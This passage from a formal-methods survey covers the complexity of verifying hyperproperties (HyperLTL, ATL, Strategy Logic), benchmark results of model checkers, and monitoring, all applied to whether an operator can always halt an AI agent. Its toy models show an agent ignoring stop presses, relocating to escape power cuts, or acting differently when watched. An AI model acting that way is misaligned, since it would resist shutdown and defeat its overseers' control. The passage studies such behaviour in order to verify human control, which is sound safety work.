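| LTL formula | S2 | NL-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| HyperLTL, k = 0 | S3 | NL-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| HyperLTL, k = 1 | S4 | PSPACE-complete | EXPSPACE-complete |
| HyperLTL, any fixed k ≥ 1 | stricter S4 (k = 2) | (k−1)-EXPSPACE-complete | k-EXPSPACE-complete |
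| HyperLTL, all formulas | | no single tower covers all formulas | nonelementary |

Only the last row is nonelementary, because it covers all of HyperLTL, whose formulas can have any number of alternations. Each formula has a fixed k, so its tower has a fixed height. Clarkson and colleagues express a range of security policies in HyperLTL, including noninterference, declassification and limits on leakage. None of these needs more than one alternation, so only the entries for k = 0 and k = 1 apply to them. If the model is tree-shaped or acyclic, the problem stays within PSPACE for any number of alternations.

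The original theorem of Clarkson and colleagues looks worse than the table because it also counts each U as an alternation. Their proof translates the model and the formula into QPTL and replaces every U with an additional quantifier. Building an automaton directly from the formula's body avoids these extra quantifiers, because the standard LTL construction handles U without them.

A formula that takes too long to check can sometimes be rewritten with fewer alternations. This is not always possible, because Rabe showed that each additional alternation allows HyperLTL to express requirements that it could not express with fewer. There is also no general procedure for recognising the formulas that can be simplified. *HyperLTL Satisfiability Is Highly Undecidable, HyperCTL\* Is Even Harder* (Fortin, Kuijer and colleagues, 2025) proves that for every n above 0, it is undecidable whether a formula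 has an equivalent with at most n alternations.

### Can any system satisfy the specification?

Before verifying a system, a developer may want to know whether any system could satisfy the specification, since its requirements may contradict each other. This is the satisfiability problem, which asks whether any nonempty set of traces satisfies a given formula. The input doesn't include a model, so the complexity differs from that of model checking. *Deciding Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner and Hahn, 2016) shows how it depends on the order of the quantifiers.

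| Quantifiers | Cost of deciding satisfiability |
|---|---|
| only "for all", or only "there is" | PSPACE-complete |
| "there is" first, then "for all" (∃\*∀\*) | EXPSPACE-complete |
| "there is" after "for all" (∀∃) | undecidable |

If a formula has only "for all" quantifiers, we only need to look for a single trace that satisfies it, because removing all but one trace from a satisfying set cannot violate the formula. All the trace variables then refer to the same trace, and the problem becomes satisfiability for LTL. For example, the formula ∀π. ∀π′. G link_π ∧ G ¬link_π′ is unsatisfiable because it requires a trace on which *link* is both always true and always false. S3 is trivially satisfiable, since a single trace agrees with itself.

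For formulas with only "there exists" quantifiers, Finkbeiner and Hahn combine the traces the formula requires into a single trace. They give each original trace its own copy of the atomic statements, so act_π and act_π′ become two separate statements in an LTL formula of the same length.

When "there exists" comes first and "for all" second, the only traces needed are those for the "there exists" variables. The procedure substitutes these traces for the "for all" variables in every possible way, making a copy of the formula's body each time. Two variables of each kind give 2² = 4 copies, and ten of each give 10¹⁰. This growth causes the additional exponential. If the number of "for all" quantifiers has a constant bound, the problem is PSPACE-complete again.

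This case matters in practice because it includes checking whether one requirement implies another. For example, suppose we want to know whether the original S3 implies its stricter version, in which the actions must agree for as long as the inputs have agreed. The procedure looks for a set of traces in which every pair satisfies the original and some pair violates the stricter version. It finds a set containing two traces that start with the same inputs but different actions, and later have different inputs, so the original does not imply the stricter version.

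A "there exists" after a "for all" can force a set of traces to be infinite. Suppose a requirement says that the operator presses stop exactly once on every trace, and that for every trace there is another on which the press comes one step later. A trace with a press at step 5 then requires one with a press at step 6, and so on. An infinite set of traces can satisfy this requirement, but no finite model does, because a model with N states that can delay the press for more than N steps can also delay it forever, which produces a trace with no press.

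Finkbeiner and Hahn use such chains to encode a puzzle called Post's correspondence problem. The player has several kinds of domino, each with one word on the top half and another on the bottom, and must lay a row in which the top and bottom spell the same text. Each kind can be used any number of times. In their example, the dominoes are a/baa, ab/aa and bba/bb. The row 3, 2, 3, 1 is a solution because both halves spell bbaabbbaa. Emil Post proved in 1946 that no algorithm can decide for every set of dominoes whether a solution exists.

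In the encoding, each trace describes a row of dominoes. The formula requires at least one trace whose top and bottom spell the same text. Every nonempty row must also start with a valid domino, and another trace must describe the same row with that domino removed. Repeating the removal until the row is empty puts each domino first in some trace, so every domino in the original row must be valid. The formula is satisfiable exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so no algorithm can decide satisfiability for all ∀∃ formulas.

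Fortin and colleagues determined how undecidable HyperLTL satisfiability is by proving it complete for Σ¹₁, the class of problems that can be stated as whether some infinite set of natural numbers has a given property expressible in arithmetic. The upper bound holds because every satisfiable HyperLTL formula is true of some countable set of traces, which a set of numbers can encode. For the lower bound, they used the problem of whether coloured tiles can cover an infinite quarter of the plane with one particular tile appearing infinitely often along an edge. This makes satisfiability harder than the halting problem. A program can confirm that another program halts by running it until it stops, but no procedure can confirm satisfiability for every satisfiable formula, or unsatisfiability for every unsatisfiable one.

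If we ask instead whether some finite model satisfies the formula, the problem is easier but still undecidable. A program can check the formula on each finite model in order of size. It will find a model that satisfies the formula if one exists, and otherwise it will run forever. According to *The Complexity of Asynchronous HyperLTL* (Regaud and Zimmermann, 2026), this version is exactly as hard as the halting problem.

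Additional alternations also affect model checking and satisfiability differently. In model checking, every alternation adds an exponential. In satisfiability, one alternation is already as hard as any number, because Corto Mascle and Martin Zimmermann showed how to translate every HyperLTL formula efficiently into one with a single alternation that is satisfiable exactly when the original is. Particular cases can still be settled. For example, the traces q and r described earlier satisfy S4, so S4 is consistent. Finkbeiner also reports that if the body of the formula is a safety property, a systematic search can confirm every case of unsatisfiability.

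### Extensions with undecidable model checking

HyperLTL compares traces step by step, which is too strict for some purposes. Suppose the agent writes a log entry whenever somebody is watching, so it acts one step later than it would unobserved. It makes the same decisions in the same order, but the delay violates S3. Several logics relax this requirement by letting traces advance at different speeds.

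Asynchronous HyperLTL does so with a trajectory, which determines which traces advance and which wait at each moment. A tolerant version of S3 could then require that for any two traces with the same inputs, the actions match along some trajectory. Regaud and Zimmermann proved that model checking for this logic is as hard as deciding the truth of statements in second-order arithmetic, which are statements about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers, with addition and multiplication. No algorithm can do either.

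Alternation isn't needed for this kind of undecidability. In *Asynchronous Extensions of HyperLTL*, Bozzelli, Peron and Sánchez (2021) studied a logic that can skip steps on which chosen statements don't change. They proved that model checking is undecidable even for formulas with only "there is" quantifiers. The proof again uses dominoes. For every row of dominoes, their model has one trace that spells out the top words and another that spells out the bottom words, with each letter tagged by the number of its domino. The formula is true if there is one trace of each kind such that the letters agree step by step and the domino numbers agree once repetitions are skipped. Two such traces exist exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

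The proof depends on comparing the same traces at two different speeds. Bozzelli and colleagues showed that if a formula uses the same rule for skipping repetitions throughout, model checking is decidable and has the same complexity as for HyperLTL. The model checker can in effect remove the repetitions from every trace and check an ordinary HyperLTL formula on what remains. For the agent that writes a log entry, it may be enough to ignore the steps where nothing relevant changes.

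Requirements about shared knowledge lead to undecidability in another way. Suppose two operators must act together to shut the agent down, and each will act only if sure that the other will. An operator knows that the stop channel has failed if it has failed on every trace that looks the same to that operator. HyperLTL can express this. It can also express that the first operator knows that the second knows, but each added level of knowledge needs one more trace. Common knowledge requires all these levels at once, so no fixed number of traces is enough.

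Frenkel and Zimmermann, in *The Complexity of Second-Order HyperLTL*, explain how quantifiers over sets of traces solve this. A statement is common knowledge on a trace if there is a set of traces that meets these conditions:

- The set contains the trace itself.
- If a trace in the set looks the same as another trace to either operator, the set contains that other trace too.
- The statement is true on every trace in the set.

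A single trace can encode a set of natural numbers, namely the steps at which some atomic statement is true. A set of traces can therefore encode a set of such sets. Frenkel and Zimmermann proved that model checking with these quantifiers is as hard as deciding truth in third-order arithmetic, which quantifies over such sets of sets and is even harder to decide than second-order arithmetic.

Common knowledge doesn't require the full logic, because one can build the necessary set step by step, starting with the given trace and adding traces that look the same to one of the operators as one already in the set, until nothing new appears. Model checking remains undecidable even if formulas may use only sets built in this way, but a tool can approximate the set with a smaller set inside it and a larger set containing it. If the statement is true on every trace in the larger set, it is common knowledge,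 and if it is false on some trace in the smaller set, it isn't. Otherwise, the tool has no answer. For finite logs of executions, the problem is decidable. *Complexity of Model Checking Second-Order Hyperproperties on Finite Structures* (Finkbeiner, Frenkel and Rohde, 2026) proves this for tree-shaped and acyclic models.

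## How do verification tools perform, and which restrictions bring the cost down?

The lower bounds for HyperLTL concern worst cases. Until 2023 nobody could measure how often such cases arise, because no tool accepted every pattern of quantifiers. MCHyper handled formulas without quantifier alternation, and the 2014 prototype handled at most one alternation. Beutner and Finkbeiner then built AutoHyper, the first complete model checker for HyperLTL, which means it settles any formula on any finite model given enough time and memory. AutoHyper uses the general algorithm, which eliminates one quantifier at a time and complements an automaton at each alternation, but it takes a shortcut at the outermost alternation.

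### Language inclusion instead of complementation

For S4, the algorithm builds an automaton that accepts exactly the traces with a suitable partner. S4 holds if this automaton accepts every trace of the model, so checking S4 is a language inclusion problem. One could solve it by building this automaton's complement and then searching for a trace of the model that the complement accepts. An inclusion checker can instead build the complement during the search, constructing only the parts that the model's traces lead to and stopping at the first trace without a partner.

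System E shows how small those parts can be. When the checker follows the path *busy, idle*, the automaton can only be in the combination (idle, *before*), which is not accepting and leads only to itself. This gives the checker a counterexample without building the rest of the complement.

Checking inclusion takes as much computation as complementation in the worst case, so using it instead helps only in practice. It also replaces only one complementation per formula. A formula with one quantifier alternation then needs no explicit complement, but a formula with two or more still needs one for each inner alternation.

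### What happened with one to four alternations

Beutner and Finkbeiner generated random models, in which every possible transition is equally likely to exist, and random formulas with one to four alternations. Each further complementation took little more time than the last, and sometimes less, although in theory it can take exponentially more. Formulas with more alternations took longer overall, but the increase was far smaller than the tower of exponentials that theory allows. They infer that the intermediate automata stay far below their worst-case size.

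This is good evidence that alternation alone doesn't make a formula intractable, but weak evidence about the formulas an engineer would write. The formulas in the lower-bound proofs force traces to record long computations, which a random formula will almost never do. A specification of human control would also have structure, and the experiment doesn't show whether that structure would keep the automata small or make them grow.

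Random graphs are also unlike most engineered systems. If each state has about ten randomly chosen successors, the system can reach almost any state in a few steps, whereas a real controller may go through a long fixed sequence of phases.

Results on actual programs were more uneven. Beutner and Finkbeiner checked generalised noninterference, which has one quantifier alternation, on small Boolean programs. AutoHyper verified a 291-state program in 1.46 seconds using the inclusion checker from the automata library Spot. On another program, with only 225 states, three of the four inclusion checkers failed to finish within a minute and the fourth took 45 seconds. The number of states does not reliably predict the running time, even for models this small.

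### Bounded checking

Bounded model checking, which looks for violations of limited length, extends to formulas with alternation. To check S4 up to depth T, a tool writes out T + 1 copies of the state variables for each trace:

∀x₀…x_T. ∃y₀…y_T. Path(x₀, …, x_T) → (Path(y₀, …, y_T) ∧ Body(x₀, …, x_T, y₀, …, y_T))

For 100 variables and 50 steps, this formula has 10,200 variables, twice as many as for an invariant. The larger problem is that its quantifiers alternate. A SAT solver looks for a single assignment, but this formula requires values for the y's for every choice of the x's. It is therefore a quantified Boolean formula (QBF), which is harder to decide (PSPACE-complete instead of NP-complete), and QBF solvers have had much less industrial development. *HyperQB* (2021) presents a QBF-based tool, earlier called HyperQube, which returns either a counterexample or a trace that the formula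 requires.

Stopping at step T makes the check incomplete, because the tool must count any obligation still open then as either failed or fulfilled. Its "holds" verdicts are reliable if it counts open obligations as failed, and its "violated" verdicts are reliable if it counts them as fulfilled. But a requirement with G is always still open at step T, so the tool can never confirm it. A requirement with F might always be fulfilled later, so checking more steps can never refute it.

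S4 contains both operators. It fails on system E because of the trace *busy, idle, idle, …*, but at every depth the tool has to allow for the possibility that stop is pressed just after the bound.

A refined version detects states that an execution can never leave, such as *idle*, and evaluates the rest of the trace exactly. It can refute S4 on system E. If we remove *idle*, S4 holds, but this version can't prove it at any depth, because the agent can stay in *busy* forever without reaching a final state.

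Beutner and Finkbeiner compared AutoHyper with HyperQube on problems from the literature. These are some of the results:

| Problem | States | HyperQube | AutoHyper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry of the Bakery protocol, 3 processes | 167 | 1.7 s | 16.2 s |
| Symmetry of the Bakery protocol, 5 processes | 996 | 17.3 s | 282.1 s |
| Known bug in SNARK, a concurrent data structure | 4,941 | 618 s | 96.1 s |
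| Shortest path on a 20 × 20 grid | 188 | 168.1 s | 1.5 s |
| Shortest path on a 60 × 60 grid | 404 | over 20 min | 88.8 s |

The shortest-path problems have the form ∃∀, because they ask for a path to the goal such that every other path takes at least as long. SNARK, with 4,941 states, was the largest model in the comparison. HyperQube did best where a violation showed up within a few steps, as in the Bakery protocol. AutoHyper spent up to 98% of its time there translating the formula's body into an automaton, so quantifier alternation was not the main bottleneck.

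The comparison favoured HyperQube in one respect, since Beutner and Finkbeiner chose in advance which depth it should use and whether it should look for a proof or a violation. A user who doesn't know the right settings has to try many combinations. HyperQube also gave the wrong answer on two of the problems, one of which was a supposedly unfair communication protocol that turned out to be fair.

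### Where the tools stand in late 2026

In November 2026, Pacheco compared six tools on 120 problems from three published collections, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. His own tool, OmegaHyper, keeps AutoHyper's algorithm but works on smaller automata. It settled 113 of the problems, including 22 that neither AutoHyper nor a modified version of it could settle. It also settled 37 that none of the bounded tools could. For 34 of those 37, the answer required proving that no trace of a certain kind exists, which a bounded tool could do only at depths far greater than it could reach.

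Two problem families, CMS and Isolation, show how the methods differ. "Combined states" is the number of reachable combinations of states when one copy of the model runs for each quantifier. CMS has three quantifiers and Isolation has two.

| Family and size | Combined states | Requirement | OmegaHyper | Fastest bounded tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMS, 2 × 2 | 10¹⁴ | holds | 84 s | no answer |
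| CMS, 3 × 3 | 10²⁶ | holds | no answer | no answer |
| CMS, 2 × 2 | 10¹⁵ | violated | 729 s | 0.5 s |
| CMS, 3 × 3 | 10²⁸ | violated | no answer | 1.7 s |
| Isolation, 3 × 2 | 10¹³ | holds | 10 s | no answer |
| Isolation, 4 × 3 | 10³⁰ | holds | no answer | no answer |
| Isolation, 3 × 2 | 10¹³ | violated | 8 s | 0.4 s |
| Isolation, 4 × 3 | 10³⁰ | violated | no answer | 1.2 s |

HyperLasso (2026), the bounded tool in these rows, looks for counterexamples that end in a loop and confirms them with an LTL model checker. Its running time depends mainly on the length of the counterexample, so it can find a short one in a very large model. OmegaHyper's running time depends on how many states the automata have. The rows marked "holds" matter most for safety assurance, and in those rows the limit lies somewhere between 10¹⁴ and 10²⁶ combined states. If the three copies of the CMS model are equally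 large, 10¹⁴ combined states correspond to about 50,000 states per copy.

Much of OmegaHyper's progress comes from attaching variables to transitions instead of storing them in states, as in the earlier PIN example. This works for variables that never change or that the environment can set freely at each step. OmegaHyper also splits formulas into parts and checks them separately. On a planning problem with four robots, this reduced the time from more than 1,000 seconds to less than one. But OmegaHyper still has to enumerate everything that evolves over time. On the 3 × 3 CMS models, it ran out of time or memory while listing states, before it began comparing traces.

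These results also provide very little evidence about formulas with several alternations, because only two of the 120 problems have more than one. Both have the prefix ∃∀∀∃∃, and OmegaHyper solved each in under a second. These two problems and the random formulas of 2023 are nearly all the practical evidence about k ≥ 2 in these studies.

Other recent tools give up completeness to find violations faster. *Finding ∀∃ Hyperbugs using Symbolic Execution* (2025) runs programs on symbols instead of concrete values. On one family of programs, it found violations in less than 30 seconds, while HyperQB and another tool came close to a 30-minute limit or exceeded it. HyperQB's counterexamples are also hard for engineers to use because, according to *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models* (2025), HyperQB reports them as the raw output of its QBF solver. That paper presents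 a tool that works at the level of a readable design instead.

In *Coinductive Proofs for Temporal Hyperliveness*, Correnson and Finkbeiner (2025) judged that automated methods scale so poorly that they appear far from being able to verify realistic systems. OmegaHyper has since raised the limit by several orders of magnitude on some problems, but it still lists states explicitly, so a detailed world model would be far too large for it.

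### Choosing the partner step by step

The general algorithm allows the partner π′ to depend on all of π, including its infinite future. A method that needs less computation chooses π′ as π unfolds. Finkbeiner credits it to Coenen and colleagues (2019) and describes it as a game. In each round, an opponent moves π along one transition of the model. A defender, who has seen π only up to that point, then moves π′. If the defender has a strategy that satisfies the formula's body however the opponent plays, the requirement holds, because the strategy supplies a partner for every trace.

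A position in this game consists of a state for π, a state for π′ and a state of a deterministic automaton for the body. A model with N states therefore gives at most N² positions for each automaton state, and solving the game takes time polynomial in N. This is a large theoretical improvement over the exact problem with one alternation, which is PSPACE-complete in N. However, the game scales worse than the exact problem with the length of the formula, and can take doubly exponential time in that length. If an engineer supplies the strategy, tools such as MCHyper only need to do an alternation-free check, which they can do on large circuits.

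The method is incomplete, because the defender may need to know the future. Suppose a system begins in *start* and moves to one of three states, all with the task input on:

- In *wait*, nobody presses stop. From the third step onwards, the task input either stays on forever or is off forever.
- In *press-on*, the operator presses stop. The agent then halts, and the task input stays on forever.
- In *press-off*, the operator presses stop. The agent then halts, and the task input is off forever.

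S4 holds here. A trace through *wait* has a partner through *press-on* if its task input stays on, and one through *press-off* if the input goes off. But the defender has to choose between *press-on* and *press-off* while π is still in *wait*, and the opponent can then choose the input that doesn't match. The defender therefore has no winning strategy, even though S4 is true.

A prophecy variable fixes this. In the example, it is one extra bit attached to π that indicates whether the task input will be on at the next step. The opponent must set the bit correctly. Since each trace has exactly one correct sequence of bit values, adding the bit doesn't change whether S4 holds, but the defender can now read it and choose the right press. The method becomes complete with suitable prophecy variables, but Beutner and Finkbeiner reported in 2023 that automatic methods for finding them could handle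 only systems with up to 20 states.

The requirement held in 61.1% of their random problems and a strategy proved it in 60.4%, so strategies missed only about one true requirement in ninety. But many of the published problems used to evaluate HyperQube have no winning strategy, so the random problems clearly overstated how often strategies are enough.

The strategy tool's theoretical advantage in speed did not appear in the measurements either. AutoHyper was faster, and its lead grew with the size of the model. The strategy tool always built the entire game, whose size can grow with the square of the model's, whereas inclusion checkers often need to explore very little. A better implementation of the strategy tool might be faster.

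Strategies also give a way to write proofs by hand. Correnson and Finkbeiner developed HyCo, a framework for the proof assistant Coq, which checks every step of a proof mechanically. For a requirement of the form ∀π. ∃π′. G φ, the user constructs a set of pairs of states. For each pair in the set and each step of the first system, the second system must have a step that satisfies φ and leads to a pair in the set. The set is much like an inductive invariant for pairs, except that the prover chooses the second system's step. This method can prove exactly the same requirements as the game, so it needs foreknowledge in the same cases, but it also applies to programs with infinitely many states.

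A game may be the best option available when model checking is undecidable, as it is in general for requirements that compare traces at different speeds. Beutner and Finkbeiner (2025) use one for these requirements in *Verifying Asynchronous Hyperproperties in Reactive Systems*. The players choose where each trace goes and also which traces advance and which wait. If the defender wins, the requirement is true. For some classes of formulas, the paper shows that the defender also wins whenever the requirement is true, which makes those classes decidable.

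### Removing the alternation

An engineer can also replace a requirement with a stricter one that has no quantifier alternation. For example, "the agent behaves in the same way whether or not anybody is observing it" has a tolerant ∀∃ version, which requires each observed trace to have a matching unobserved trace, and a strict ∀∀ version. If the engineer uses the strict version, self-composition can check it.

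However, the strict version does not imply the tolerant one. In a model where somebody is always watching and the agent's actions depend only on its inputs, the strict version holds but the tolerant one fails, because no unobserved trace exists. The replacement is sound only if the model has an unobserved trace for every sequence of inputs, which the engineer has to establish separately. Beutner and Finkbeiner note in their 2025 account of AutoHyper that tools cannot check this automatically. They contrast the replacement with using strategies, which also strengthens the requirement but is always sound.

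For deterministic systems, the quantifier alternation can be removed without changing what the property means. If the inputs, including whether somebody is watching, determine the whole trace, then each set of inputs has only one unobserved trace, so "there is such a trace with the same actions" means the same as "every such trace has the same actions". Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner give the example of noninterference, which needs no alternation for deterministic systems but has the form ∀∀∃ for nondeterministic ones.

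Treating a randomised agent's random seed as an input makes the agent deterministic, but it also makes the requirement stricter. For each seed, the agent must act the same whether or not it is watched. The tolerant version requires only that any behaviour seen when the agent is watched also be possible when it is not.

### Models without cycles

Restricting the model can help even more than restricting the formula. Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner studied tree-shaped models, where every state except the root has exactly one predecessor, and acyclic models, where paths can branch and rejoin but never return to an earlier state. In both cases, only the final states repeat. The table gives the complexity in the size of the model, and in every cell the problem is complete for the class shown.

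| Alternations | Tree | Acyclic | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0 | L | NL | NL |
| k = 1 | L | NP or coNP | PSPACE |
| fixed k ≥ 1 | L | level k of the polynomial hierarchy | (k−1)-EXPSPACE |
| all formulas | L for each formula | PSPACE | nonelementary |

In a tree, every trace ends at a different leaf, so a tree with n states has at most n traces. A machine can try every combination of leaves using one pointer per quantifier. It evaluates the formula's body by walking back from the leaves to the root, recording at each step which subformulas are true. For a fixed formula, this takes a fixed number of pointers and bits, whatever the order of the quantifiers.

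An acyclic model can have far more traces than states. For example, a chain of 20 forks whose branches rejoin has 61 states and about a million traces. But each trace takes at most n steps before it starts repeating its last state, so each is short enough to write down. A machine can therefore refute S4 by guessing a trace π and using an ordinary graph search to confirm that π has no partner. This puts S4 in coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers can be checked quickly given the right evidence, which here is π.

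Each further alternation adds another round of guessing. The polynomial hierarchy classifies problems by the number of such rounds, with NP and coNP as its first level, and all its levels lie within PSPACE. Polynomial memory is enough for any number of alternations, because the machine can store one trace for each quantifier and try all combinations in turn. When the formula is part of the input, the problem is PSPACE-complete for both trees and acyclic models.

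Some systems already have these shapes. Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner mention security protocols such as TLS, which go through a fixed sequence of phases. Any other model can be converted to such a shape if only its first T steps matter. The conversion copies every state for each time from 0 to T and makes each transition lead from a copy at one time to a copy at the next. Every transition moves forward in time, so the result has no cycles. A model with N states becomes one with up to N × (T + 1) states.

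A million states and 1,000 steps require about a billion copies, and a year of operation at one step per second requires about 3 × 10¹³. Turning the same model into a tree is infeasible because each possible history needs its own branch. With ten transitions from each state, the tree has 10⁵⁰ leaves after 50 steps.

A finite horizon lowers the complexity of checking S4 from PSPACE-complete to coNP-complete in the size of the unrolled model, which still has no known polynomial-time algorithm. The gain is much larger for formulas with more quantifier alternations, where it removes the tower of exponentials. However, the result does not cover anything the agent does after step T. The end of the horizon also distorts liveness requirements. If the operator presses stop at the last step, the unrolled model repeats that step forever and the agent never halts, so S2 fails even for system A. The specification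 has to exempt late presses or include a deadline.

### Monitoring instead of verifying

A monitor checks a system's actual executions as they happen. It needs no model and need not search through possible behaviours, but it cannot detect a violation before it happens.

A monitor for a trace property needs very little memory. To check that the agent has halted one step after any press of stop, the monitor stores one bit and can discard each execution once it ends. A monitor for a hyperproperty must generally keep past traces, because the next execution may conflict with any of them. Under S3, for example, tomorrow's run would conflict with one from last year if it had the same inputs but different actions.

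Bonakdarpour encountered a real information leak in a conference management website. For papers with pending decisions, the site showed authors a column for the presentation session. The column read "not yet assigned" for one paper and was empty for another. Comparing these entries with those for papers with known decisions revealed that the programme chair had accepted the first paper and rejected the second, though neither entry revealed anything alone. A monitor can detect such a leak only by comparing several executions.

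Finkbeiner describes the basic algorithm for formulas that have only "for all" quantifiers and whose body is a safety property. For every combination of traces seen so far, the monitor stores the current state of an automaton that recognises violations. Whenever the current trace advances by a step, the monitor updates every combination that includes it. With two quantifiers, the monitor has to compare the thousandth trace with 999 earlier ones at each step, and by the end it stores states for about half a million pairs.

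RVHyper reduces this work by storing traces in a tree, so that traces with the same beginning store that part only once, and by skipping comparisons that are redundant because the requirement is symmetric or transitive. Storing one trace per sequence of inputs is enough for the version of S3 in which actions must agree as long as inputs have agreed. Other tools store constraints on future traces instead of the traces already seen.

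A monitor doesn't need to remember past runs if the number of traces is fixed and they all arrive together. An operator could run two copies of the agent side by side on the same inputs and watch only one of them. The monitor then needs to store only the current state of one automaton for the pair. This checks S3 for those two runs, but it doubles the computation needed to run the agent.

Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner treat a stored log as a model and check the formula again as the log grows. If the log is a tree, checking a fixed formula takes logarithmic memory beyond the log itself. If traces in the log share common endings as well as common beginnings, the log is smaller but becomes an acyclic graph. For noninterference in a nondeterministic system, this raises the complexity of checking from L-complete to coNP-complete, so a smaller log can take much longer to check.

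## What does it cost to check that a human is able to intervene?

S5 holds in system A and fails in system C, although the two have the same traces, so comparing traces cannot show whether a system satisfies S5. A model checker has to examine what can still happen from each reachable state. Before that, someone has to decide what "can" means in "the operator can bring about a halt".

### Three meanings of "can"

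On the weakest reading of "able to intervene", every reachable state has some path to a halt. Computation tree logic (CTL), which Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson introduced in 1981, expresses this as AG EF halt, where A means "on all paths from here" and E means "on some path from here".

That path may depend on the agent choosing to obey. A stronger reading requires the operator to have a strategy, a rule for choosing moves, that forces a halt whatever the agent does. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) introduced ATL, a logic for such statements. In ATL, ⟨⟨op⟩⟩ F halt means "the operator has a strategy that guarantees an eventual halt", and S5 becomes AG ⟨⟨op⟩⟩ F halt. The paper calls the CTL reading collaborative possibility and the ATL reading adversarial possibility. Its example is a memory system in which every processor must always be able to read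 and write. Engineers had specified this in CTL, which only requires that all the processors could cooperate to give one of them access.

The third reading adds that the operator's strategy may use only what the operator can observe.

System F separates the first two readings. It is a game in which each state belongs to the player who moves next.

| State | Who moves | Possible moves |
|---|---|---|
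| *desk* | operator | wait (to *working*), press stop (to *pressed*) |
| *working* | agent | carry on (to *desk*), move to another site (to *moved*) |
| *pressed* | agent | obey (to *halted*), carry on (to *ignored*) |
| *ignored* | operator | cut the power (to *halted*), give up (to *desk*) |
| *moved* | operator | wait (to *moved*), press stop (to *asked*) |
| *asked* | agent | obey (to *halted*), carry on (to *moved*) |
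| *halted* | nobody | stay |

The operator can cut the power at the first site but not at the second. AG EF halt holds, because even in the state *moved* the operator might press stop and the agent might obey. The ATL version fails, because an agent that has moved can ignore every press of stop.

S4 neither implies nor follows from either reading. If the task input is always on, F satisfies S4, because every trace has the partner *desk, pressed, halted, …*. System C also satisfies S4 but fails even the CTL reading. Now suppose that the task input in system A is on except when pressing stop switches it off. The operator can then always force a halt, but S4 fails because a trace whose task input stays on has no partner.

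### Searching backwards from the halt

To check AG EF halt, the model checker starts with the set of states where the agent has halted and repeatedly adds every state with at least one transition into the set. In F, the first round adds *ignored*, *pressed* and *asked*, the second adds *desk* and *moved*, and the third adds *working*. The set now contains every reachable state, so the formula holds.

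For ATL, the model checker adds a state where the operator moves if at least one move leads into the set, but adds a state where the agent moves only if every move does. The resulting set is called the attractor of the halted states.

| Round | State added | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | *halted* | the agent has halted |
| 1 | *ignored* | the operator can cut the power |
| 2 | *pressed* | both of the agent's moves lead into the set |
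| 3 | *desk* | the operator can press stop |
| 4 | none | |

The states *working*, *moved* and *asked* stay outside. From *working*, the agent can move to the other site and then avoid a halt forever.

The attractor also gives the operator a strategy, which is to press stop at *desk* and cut the power at *ignored*. The strategy depends only on the current state. Under it, the agent halts from a state that joined the attractor in round *n* within *n* steps, so it halts from *desk* within three. But if the operator waits even once, the agent can escape. The formula ⟨⟨op⟩⟩ F halt is therefore true at the start, while S5, which requires the formula to hold in every reachable state, is false. If engineers prevent the agent from leaving the first site, *working* joins the attractor in round 4, the other two states become unreachable, and S5 holds.

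Both searches take time linear in the size of the model. For ATL, the model checker counts the moves from each agent state that still lead outside the set, and adds the state to the set when its count reaches zero. This way it uses each transition only once, so the search takes about as long as checking S1. For a longer formula, it repeats such a search for each subformula, so the total time is proportional to m × f, where m is the number of transitions and f is the length of the formula.

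In complexity theory, checking an ATL formula is still harder than checking a CTL formula. For a fixed CTL formula the problem is in NL, because a nondeterministic machine can guess a path to a halt. For ATL a single path is not enough, because the machine has to consider every reply the agent might make. Alur and colleagues show that checking ATL is P-complete even for a fixed formula.

Liveness arguments often rely on fairness assumptions, and here one could assume that the agent won't ignore the button forever. Under strong fairness, an agent with infinitely many opportunities to obey must take infinitely many of them, so the operator could force a halt from *moved* by pressing repeatedly. Weak fairness only covers an opportunity that stays open without interruption, so it doesn't help in F, where the opportunity disappears whenever the game returns to *moved*. ATL model checking remains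 polynomial with weak fairness assumptions but is PSPACE-complete with strong ones, unless their number is bounded. Strong fairness may be a reasonable assumption for an unreliable network link, but making it for an agent that might resist shutdown means assuming much of what the check is supposed to establish.

### More complicated goals

ATL allows only one temporal operator after each ⟨⟨ ⟩⟩. Suppose halts are temporary, and the operator should be able to pause the agent again and again while still getting work out of it:

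⟨⟨op⟩⟩ (G F halt ∧ G F act)

This needs ATL\*, in which the goal can be any LTL formula. Alur and colleagues proved that ATL\* model checking is complete for doubly exponential time (2EXPTIME). The Büchi automaton for an LTL formula can be exponentially larger than the formula, and it may guess what will happen later. An operator cannot act on such a guess, because the agent hasn't yet decided what to do. The model checker therefore needs a deterministic automaton, and determinization can add a second exponential to the size.

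The lower bound comes from program synthesis, the problem of deciding whether some program can satisfy a given LTL formula on every input. The reduction uses a game of fixed size, so all the difficulty comes from the formula. If the length of the formula is bounded, model checking for ATL\* is P-complete, as it is for ATL.

Strategy Logic is more expressive because it gives strategies names. *Reasoning About Strategies* (Mogavero, Murano and colleagues, 2011) develops a version for any number of players. In it, one can write "there is a strategy x such that for every strategy z, if both operators follow x and the agent follows z, the agent eventually halts". This describes two operators working from the same written procedure, which ATL\* cannot express.

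Model checking for the full logic is nonelementary, and it is k-EXPSPACE-hard for formulas with k alternations between "there is a strategy" and "for all strategies". But for a fixed formula, the time is only polynomial in the size of the model, whereas for HyperLTL it also grows as a tower of exponentials in the size of the model.

The requirement about the shared procedure belongs to a fragment that is easier to check, in which each group of strategy quantifiers has a single goal. Mogavero and colleagues showed that this fragment is 2EXPTIME-complete, no harder than ATL\*. In this fragment, a player can choose the next move knowing only what the other strategies do on the history that actually occurred. With several goals, the choice may also depend on what those strategies would have done on other histories.

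### An operator who sees only part of what the agent does

All these results assume that the operator sees the complete state of the system, including the agent's private state. Suppose instead that the agent runs on one of two servers, the operator can cut the power to one server at a time, and the control panel shows only whether the agent is still running.

The model checker can handle this by tracking the operator's knowledge, meaning the set of states the system might be in. At first the set is {left, right}. If the agent cannot switch servers, the operator cuts the power on the left first. If the agent is still running after that, the set shrinks to {right}, and cutting the power on the right stops it. The panel looks the same before each cut, so the operator has to remember the first one.

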